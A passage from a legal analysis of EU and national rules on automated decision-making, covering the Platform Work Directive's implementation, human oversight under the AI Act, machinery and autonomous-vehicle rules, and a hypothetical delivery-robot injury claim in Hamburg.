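| Germany, public authorities | Anyone who receives an administrative act | No | Objection where available, otherwise court |
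| Netherlands | People affected by a decision under a legal obligation or public task | No | Article 22(3) rights against private controllers, normally an objection against authorities |
| Ireland | People affected by a decision that legislation authorises or requires | No | Representations, intervention and appeal, unless the request is granted |
| Hungary, public authorities (2016 code) | Applicants in cases without discretion | No | New, full procedure on request within five days if no appeal is available |
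| Finland, public authorities | Anyone who receives an authority's decision | No, but an official may first assess points that need judgment | Free correction by a person, unless the request is granted |
| Platform Work Directive | Anyone working through a platform, including the self-employed | Yes | Human must decide on suspension or closure, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks |

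### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than any of these national laws for the people it covers. Member States had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to digital labour platforms, which are services provided at least partly online that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It excludes services whose main purpose is to share assets, such as holiday flats.

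The directive is best known for presuming that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, but its chapter on algorithmic management also protects the self-employed. According to recital 54, this is because software affects their data and earnings in much the same way as it affects employees'.

The directive defines automated decision-making systems to include those that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, such as decisions on recruitment, pay, assignments, working time, safety and the closure of accounts. Litigation under Article 22 has been dominated by disputes over whether a human really made the decision. The directive applies even if a platform shows that a human did, because the software still supported the decision. The interview that led one of the Uber drivers in Amsterdam to lose his right to information would not have mattered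 under the directive.

*When is a decision automated* supports this approach with empirical data. It argues that the definitions in the GDPR and the EU's AI legislation miss much of real practice, where systems assist human decision-makers rather than replace them.

### A human must decide, and a human must answer

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exceptions, and it has no separate test for how long a suspension lasts. Recital 46 describes a restriction as any limit on the person's ability to work through the account, so even a one-hour block seems to need a human decision.

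*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, but even half that error rate would be hard to defend for a decision that cuts off someone's income.

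The rule requires platforms to pay for staff at all hours. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has threatened her, someone who can suspend him must be on duty. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one. It is also unclear how much thought the human must give the decision, because neither Article 10(5) nor Article 22 defines a real decision, so the employee who reviewed 400 flags a day could continue at that pace.

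Other parts of the directive make that less attractive. The people who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This addresses the worry that reviewers will put their employer first. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or switching it off.

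A platform worker can also ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform closes her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, about half the GDPR's basic time limit, and give adequate reasons.

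Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March. She requests a review on 10 March, so the platform must reply by 24 March. If the closure violated her rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If that means the original decision, the deadline was 15 March, nine days before the reply was due. If it means the decision on the review, the platform may have until 7 April. The first reading follows the wording more closely, but the second makes more practical sense when a worker complains late. National legislators could give couriers a clear date by specifying which decision counts.

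### Consent, forbidden data and enforcement

According to recital 39 of the directive, a platform should also not rely on workers' consent to process their data, given the imbalance of power between platform and worker. In *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR*, Nišević, Sears and colleagues had counted the problems of consent among the GDPR's weaknesses, because people may not understand the consequences of an automated decision even after a clear explanation.

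Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work, or to predict whether workers will join a union or take collective action. Platforms also may not identify a worker by comparing her face with a database of many people, but they may check that a face matches the account holder's photo if the GDPR allows it.

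Data protection authorities enforce these rules together with the GDPR and can impose fines up to the same maximum. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. This should help drivers when only the company knows what its reviewers did, as happened in Amsterdam.

Article 11, which provides for explanation and review, does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint procedure. That regulation covers traders who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. It may not cover Uber drivers, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber's service was transport rather than mere intermediation. The exclusion is limited to Article 11, so a human must still make any decision to suspend a business user.

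### Which states met the deadline

By 2 December 2026, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had adopted the laws needed to implement the directive. Haász (2026) reported this two days later in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, citing a survey by EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three states on 1 December, not including Lithuania.

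Lithuania's parliament voted just before 2 December, the directive's deadline for states to bring their laws into force. ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, published on 1 December, quotes Laurynas Šedvydis, chair of the parliament's human rights committee, as saying that the country was doing slightly more than the minimum. But the changes apply only from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio* ("From January"), so strictly speaking Lithuania is also a month late.

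Logistikauudised's *Tööõiguse ekspert* (2026) describes Estonia's new Platform Work Act as reducing algorithms' power over couriers and drivers. The act requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest those decisions, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). Slovakia acted earlier with a law that Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026) described in September as tightening conditions for platforms and protecting the people who work through them.

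Other Member States are at very different stages of implementing the Platform Work Directive. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) explains that Czechia has published a draft whose main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027. Finland consulted on a draft until the end of August, although the working group of government, employers and unions behind it had not agreed, according to the government announcement *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026). In Poland, Kowalik could discuss a draft only in November, after many months of waiting (*Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej*, 2026).

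Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by December, and France's labour minister had admitted that his country would miss the deadline. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), the German government confirmed in May that it was working on a law and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. Such a law would not cover the warehouse worker whose employer let software dismiss her. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of the German debate, criticises the debate for narrowing to questions of legal classification, although the directive sets only minimum standards and leaves states free to do more.

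On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 ordered Germany to pay EUR 34 million for delays in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

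A directive normally cannot impose duties on a private company until a state has turned it into national law. So until Denmark does this, a courier in Copenhagen cannot sue her platform for breaking Article 10(5), though a Danish court should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but the platform may argue that it does not apply because a human took part in the decision.

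### Spain and other forerunners

Some states had acted before the directive. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 presumed that people who deliver goods for platforms are employees. It also gave workers' representatives the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to a job. This right applies in every company with a works council, not just platforms, and whether or not the decision is solely automated. But it covers only general information about a system and does not entitle individual workers to human review of their own cases.

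Enforcement was slow. EUobserver reported that some companies changed their practices, while the largest, Glovo, continued to use self-employed couriers. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* describes research that found the authorities had enforced no penalties against the company under investigation a year after the law took effect. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Spanish authorities are now seeking about EUR 450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. The dispute is about employment status rather than algorithms, but a platform that can ignore the law's employment rules for years has little reason to fear enforcement of its rules on algorithms.

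In 2022 Italy required employers to inform workers about automated systems used for recruitment, assignments, monitoring and dismissal. A year later, after employers objected to the burden, the government brought back the "solely" condition by limiting the duty to fully automated systems. The directive now requires Italy to cover systems that only support decisions, at least for platforms.

Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear other countries will use the new directive to weaken existing labour laws. Under Article 26, states may not use it to justify lowering the protection that platform workers already have, and they may always adopt rules more favourable to these workers.

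### Whether national variety helps or harms

Castets-Renard (2019), in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, argues that the GDPR gave Member States too much flexibility. In her view, the resulting rules are too weak and too varied to protect Europeans properly, and they undermine the single digital market that the Commission wanted. She also doubts the safeguards themselves, because a right to reach a human does not ensure that the human can understand the system.

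She wrote that the GDPR contained no right to an individual explanation, a criticism that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since weakened, but her point about the differences between national rules still holds. A lender that operates in ten countries may be allowed to automate a decision in one and need an employee for it in another. Customers suffer too, because few people know which country's rules apply to an online service.

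However, much of the variety concerns public authorities, where it does little harm to trade because bodies such as the Finnish and French tax offices do not compete and already follow their own administrative law. National rules also fill gaps in EU law. The family refused a nursery place gets an explanation in France because the French Parliament legislated for partly automated decisions, which the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not cover. One state's rule can also later become law across the EU, as the French rule of 1978 did.

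The case for a common rule is stronger for private companies that work across borders, and the EU has started to provide one sector by sector. Besides the Platform Work Directive, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. A bank can no longer avoid the rules by adding an employee at the end of the process, so they are stronger than Article 22 in credit, the field that the legislators of 1995 and 2016 had in mind. However, protection now depends on the type of contract. Couriers and borrowers have rights even when software only advises, but tenants whose landlords consult a score do not.

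### Whether any of these laws reaches physical acts

These laws were all designed for decisions that can be issued in writing. The French code covers individual administrative decisions, the Finnish rules cover administrative matters, and section 37 of the German act covers insurance claims, so none of them applies to a robot that blocks a pavement.

German administrative law comes closest to an exception. An administrative act is any official measure that regulates an individual case with direct effect outside the authority, and it does not have to be in writing. German courts treat a traffic sign as such an act, addressed to everyone who passes, and lawyers generally treat a red light the same way. An automated barrier that orders one driver to stop could therefore come under section 35a. But if a police robot pushed someone aside, German lawyers would probably call this a purely factual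 act, and section 35a would not apply.

The general clauses in French, Dutch and Irish law use much the same concept of a decision as Article 22, so whether they cover a machine's movements depends on how courts read that article. If courts read it broadly, the Dutch exception could be important, because a city that runs a driverless shuttle might argue that it is performing a public task. But the exception does not cover profiling, which can include predicting a person's movements. The city might therefore lose the exception if its shuttle predicts where an identifiable pedestrian will walk, which it needs to do to drive safely. No court has decided this, and a legislature that wants driverless shuttles would do better to authorise them expressly.

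The Platform Work Directive addresses physical harm indirectly. It covers decisions that affect workers' health and safety, and it bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed workers or endanger them. If an app gives a courier 12 minutes for a route that takes 18 on icy roads, she can ask why and demand a review. If she is an employee, the platform must also assess the risk in advance. A pedestrian hit by the hurrying courier, or by a robot doing the same job, has no such rights because the pedestrian does not work for the platform.

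## Human oversight duties in AI, machinery and vehicle law

EU and national laws on AI, machinery and vehicles require companies to build many physical systems so that people can monitor and stop them. These duties may protect a pedestrian whom Article 22 does not. They apply while the machine is running, even if it processes no personal data, and nobody has to ask for them. However, the people they protect can seldom enforce them directly.

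### Human oversight under the AI Act

The human oversight duties in the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as recognising faces from a distance, assessing credit and managing workers. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

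Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left Article 14 unchanged.

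Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer, which uses the system professionally, must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Data protection regulators expect much the same of a human reviewer, but the consequences of falling short differ. If a bank's reviewer has no real authority, the bank's decisions are solely automated and may be unlawful under Article 22 of the GDPR. A deployer whose overseer lacks authority risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the AI Act gives the affected person no right to have the decision changed.

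She can complain to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but it has no duty to resolve her case.

Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although legislators may waive this for the police and border authorities. The shopping centre with the security robot could therefore no longer keep the door locked on a match alone. With ten false matches a day, the second check would increase the time guards spend on them from 20 to 40 minutes.

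### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as systems that control road traffic.

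Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely", so a warehouse worker could use its right to an explanation even if a manager had read the software's recommendation and signed her dismissal. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she might first have to prove that the manager's review was a formality. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so in a fully automated case she would normally use the GDPR's right of access instead.

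An explanation is all she can demand under Article 86. The deployer does not have to hear her side or reconsider the decision.

Most physical systems fall outside Article 86 because Annex III lists uses rather than types of machine. It covers the face-matching robot and software that manages warehouse workers. A surgical robot may need human oversight under Article 14 because it is a medical device, but the AI Act does not give its patient a right to an explanation. The Act also gives no such right to a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi.

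### New dates and a new place for machinery

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the AI omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The omnibus also postponed those rules, so people probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027.

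Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. For example, if a company sells its first face-matching security robot on 30 November 2027 and 5,000 identical ones over the next four years, none of them would have to comply with Article 14 unless the buyer is a public authority, in which case the deadline is 2 August 2030.

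The omnibus also changed which law governs AI in machinery by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and Articles 14, 26 and 86 are not among them. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that in principle a machinery manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

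According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the protection is being moved to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

This describes the manufacturer's duties fairly, but the Commission's list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers. Unless the Commission goes further than it has to, a company that runs an AI-controlled machine will have to buy one that a human can oversee, but neither regulation will expressly require it to assign a competent person to do so. Workplace safety law may require this to protect employees, but not to protect passers-by.

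The move should not affect the security robot's face matching, which is high-risk because of its use, not because it is part of a machine. Legislators chose a weaker link to the AI Act for cars. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles, but it has no deadline for adding them.

### Supervising and stopping autonomous machines

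*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, as a document published by the Austrian Parliament pointed out. The regulation includes rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator constantly interacting with it. The regulation covers warehouse robots and many delivery robots, but not cars, most household appliances or machines built for the police.

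An autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or be able to detect people, pets and obstacles near it. The manufacturer must provide both if the risk assessment requires it. The regulation protects anyone in the danger zone, whether or not they can be identified.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alerts her to dangerous situations that require her to intervene. She may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when she can see its surroundings directly or on a screen. The machine must keep performing its safety functions while it carries out her orders, so an order to start should not override its ability to detect people.

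The machine must be designed so that it cannot operate when the supervisory function is switched off. But the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent" and sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A company could apparently switch on the function for 80 robots and have only one employee watching the screen, or nobody for a few minutes.

A passer-by may also be unable to stop the robot. The regulation generally requires emergency stop devices, but it exempts the travelling function, which has separate braking rules. A delivery robot therefore does not seem to need a stop button that pedestrians can press.

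Some of the rules require manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible and to follow principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". This could help the warehouse worker whose software keeps raising her pace, if she counts as an operator of the robots that bring her the shelves. It would not entitle her to a review of her target.

If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and uses software for safety, the regulation also requires its control system to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The data are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation, so someone injured by the machine cannot use this provision to obtain them.

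### The ten-second handover under UN Regulation 157

In a car that drives itself only some of the time, the driver is the human backup. UN Regulation 157, which the EU applies when it approves new types of car, covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original 2020 version limited them to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

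While the system is active, the driver may stop watching the road but must remain able to take over, and the car must check that she is available. When it approaches the end of the motorway or another situation it cannot handle, it signals her to take control. If she does not respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the signal before it begins to stop.

A car at constant speed covers 139 metres in ten seconds at 50 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car then slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes another 163 metres, for a total of 524 metres.

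The handover is therefore unsuitable for sudden danger. If the car ahead brakes hard, the system must brake or swerve by itself, without waiting ten seconds for the driver. The handover works for problems the car can predict from far enough away, such as a motorway exit.

Other road users cannot demand that the driver take over, but they may benefit from the data the car must store on when the system was active and when it prompted the driver to take control. After a crash, these data can establish whether the driver or the software was driving.

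### EU approval of driverless vehicles

A fully automated vehicle may have no driver to hand over to. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how manufacturers can obtain EU approval for the driving systems of such vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a fixed area or between fixed points, as well as automated parking. As adopted, it was limited to small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year.

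The manufacturer must show the authority that the system can handle its driving task and stop safely when something goes wrong. Depending on the safety concept, the system may have an operator on board or a remote operator, who can help the vehicle but does not drive it. EU approval only establishes that the vehicle is fit for sale, and each Member State decides whether and where it may operate without a driver. The human supervisor's duties therefore depend largely on national law.

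### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's act on autonomous driving, in force since 28 July 2021, allows driverless vehicles on public roads in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must first grant the vehicle an operating permit. The act also requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle.

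The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a broken-down van and can pass it only by crossing a solid white line, which would break traffic law. The robotaxi must stop in a safe place, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. She may approve it if the data allow her to assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If she specifies a manoeuvre herself, the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would put people at risk.

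The supervisor must also switch off the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must stop safely on its own. Once it has stopped, she must immediately contact the people inside and take any necessary safety measures. An ordinance of 2022 sets out the technical training and driving licence she needs. The vehicle's keeper, normally its owner or operator, must take out liability insurance for her as well.

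This resembles human intervention under Article 22(3) in one respect, since a person with authority examines a particular situation and can change the outcome. But she acts in response to a request from the vehicle, usually before it moves. A wheelchair user blocked by the stationary robotaxi has no right under the act to require her to review the situation.

The act is best known for its rule on unavoidable accidents. The vehicle's software must aim to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would cause harm, it must give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked car rather than a cyclist. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics, for example by steering towards an old man to spare a young woman because of their ages.

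The ban has no express rule on whether the software may steer towards one person to avoid five. The government's ethics commission had suggested in 2017 that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, though it rejected offsetting one victim against another. The ban does not stop a car from slowing down more when it detects children, because slowing down does not involve choosing whom to endanger.

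An individual cannot require anyone to test whether the software complies with the ban. The authority checks this when it grants the permit, and an injured person would probably have to allege a breach in a claim for damages.

Under German law, the vehicle's keeper must store data such as its position and speed, and the supervisor's approvals, when there is an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. An injured person can demand these data from the keeper if she needs them to pursue a claim. This is more useful to her than the Machinery Regulation's log, which only the authorities can request.

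A person injured by a motor vehicle does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries that its operation causes, except in cases of force majeure, though the injured person's own carelessness can reduce the compensation. For automated and autonomous driving, liability for death and injury is capped at EUR 10 million per accident, twice the normal limit.

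### Remote intervention in France

France adopted its rules in 2021 and has applied them since September 2022. Driverless services may carry passengers only on routes or in zones the organisers have defined in advance, and only after a safety assessment involving an approved outside body.

An authorised person outside the vehicle may switch the driving system on or off, order it to carry out, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre that it proposes, and change the route or the stops. She needs training and the right driving licence. Like her German counterpart, her job is to keep the service safe, and a pedestrian has no right to require her to intervene.

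Under French law, the driver of a car that drives itself only part of the time is generally not criminally liable for the car's driving while the system is in control and she is using it as intended. If someone is injured during that time, the manufacturer can be criminally liable for the injury, but only if it was at fault.

Compensation does not depend on any of this. Under a 1985 law on road accidents, an injured pedestrian can claim from the insurer of a motor vehicle involved in the accident. She loses her claim for injuries only if her fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident, or if she deliberately sought the harm. Children under 16 and people over 70 have stronger protection.

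### The duties compared with Article 22

| Law | Whom does it protect? | Can she invoke it herself? | When does a human act? | What remedy does she have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone about whom software takes a significant decision | Yes | After the decision, on request | A new decision, a complaint, or damages for a breach |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Anyone a high-risk system could harm | No, but she can complain | While the system runs | An authority may fine the company or order changes |
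| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | Yes | After the decision, on request | An explanation |
| Machinery Regulation | Anyone near the machine | No, but she can alert the authority | While the machine runs, especially after an alert | An authority may order a withdrawal or recall |
| UN Regulation 157 | Occupants and other road users | No | When the car asks the driver to take over | None in the regulation itself |
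| German act of 2021 | Passengers and other road users | Not the supervision, but she can demand accident data | When the vehicle needs approval, signals a problem or has stopped | Accident data, and compensation from the keeper |
| French rules of 2021 | Passengers and other road users | No | During the journey | Compensation under the 1985 law |

### Example: a delivery robot breaks a translator's wrist

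In June 2027 a delivery robot travelling at 6 km/h turns on a pavement in Hamburg and knocks over a self-employed translator. She breaks her wrist, loses EUR 3,000 in earnings and needs new glasses costing EUR 400. The manufacturer put the robot on the market in March 2027. The delivery company's supervisor is responsible for 40 robots and does not see the collision.

Article 22 probably helps the translator no more than it helped the cyclist injured by the swerving robotaxi. Like the cyclist, though, the translator can ask the company for a copy of any video in which it can identify her.

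The oversight duties in the AI Act do not help her either. The robot is machinery, and the Act's high-risk duties would not yet have applied in June 2027 anyway. UN Regulation 157 covers cars. The French rules were written for passenger services, so they would not cover a parcel robot even if the accident had happened in Lyon.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the robot needed a way of detecting the pedestrian because it was not working in an enclosed zone. She can report the accident to the market surveillance authority, which can ask for the safety log and order a recall if the model is dangerous. This may protect other pedestrians, but it does not compensate her for the glasses.

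The German rules on road accidents might do so. Keepers of vehicles that can go no faster than 20 km/h are normally exempt from strict liability, but the 2021 act removed this exemption for vehicles driving autonomously under its rules. If the robot counts as such a vehicle, the company must compensate her without proof of fault. If it is a small pavement robot without the equipment the act requires, she may have to prove that the company was careless. The ratio of 40 robots per supervisor would then be useful evidence, particularly if the robot had sent an alert that nobody read.

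She could also claim from the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for Member States to write it into national law, and it expressly treats software as a product. She does not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, but she must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

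The directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as the rule on detecting people. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. She could not have claimed for her glasses under the old directive, which excluded property damage below EUR 500.

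She should act quickly, however, because the Machinery Regulation requires the robot's safety data to be available for only one year, while she generally has three to bring her claim. It is also unclear whether a court can order the disclosure of a log that the regulation reserves for the authorities. The better view is probably that it can, since the manufacturer could otherwise use a safety rule to withhold evidence, but the company that holds the data is likely to argue the opposite.

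Suppose the log shows that the robot detected her, alerted the supervisor and began to brake, but that she stepped backwards into its path too late for any robot to stop. The robot was then probably not defective, and the manufacturer would owe her nothing. Her claim against the delivery company would be stronger if the supervisor had ignored an earlier alert about a faulty brake. A duty of human oversight can therefore help an injured person indirectly, by giving the court a standard for judging the people responsible for the machine.

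### Whether oversight makes the individual right unnecessary

A robot designer might argue that these duties make Article 22 unnecessary for physical systems. An overseer can stop a machine before it hurts anyone, whereas a reviewer under Article 22(3) may take a month. Oversight also protects people whom nobody can identify, even if they do not know their rights. Lazcoz and de Hert think the procedural duty they propose fits the AI Act's model better than an individual right does.

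The argument is convincing for collisions. The translator needed a robot that detected her and a supervisor who answered alerts. After the collision, she needed compensation rather than a review of the robot's turn.

It is much weaker when a machine refuses someone something. In the shopping centre example, the robot makes ten false matches a day. If two guards checked each match separately and each wrongly confirmed one in ten, both would be wrong in one case in 100, provided their mistakes were independent. The centre would then wrongly turn away one visitor every ten days. But their mistakes are not independent. A woman who closely resembles a banned shoplifter is likely to mislead both guards, and she may be turned away every time she comes.

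The people overseeing the robot might not notice, because two people have confirmed each match and the log contains no fault. Under Article 86, she could find out what part the robot played, but she could contest the result only under Article 22, and only if the guards' checks were so superficial that the decision was still solely automated. If the guards really checked the match, she would have to rely on the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data.

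Lazcoz and de Hert consider oversight insufficient because the person affected cannot see the human in the loop and has no right to be told about them or to contact them. Mike also concludes that an explanation is not enough without both genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the decision. The AI Act is consistent with this view, since it expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

Oversight duties also depend on enforcement. An authority that inspects a few models a year will not learn that one supervisor is watching 40 robots unless someone complains. Experiments also suggest that having a person review a machine's output does not by itself correct its mistakes.

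Legislators could bring the two kinds of protection closer together with a small addition to existing duties. Germany already requires the technical supervisor to contact the people inside a vehicle that has stopped. It could also require the supervisor to answer people outside, through a telephone number or a call button on the vehicle. The wheelchair user stuck behind a stationary robotaxi could then reach the one person able to move it, without first having to show that the robotaxi had made a decision about him.
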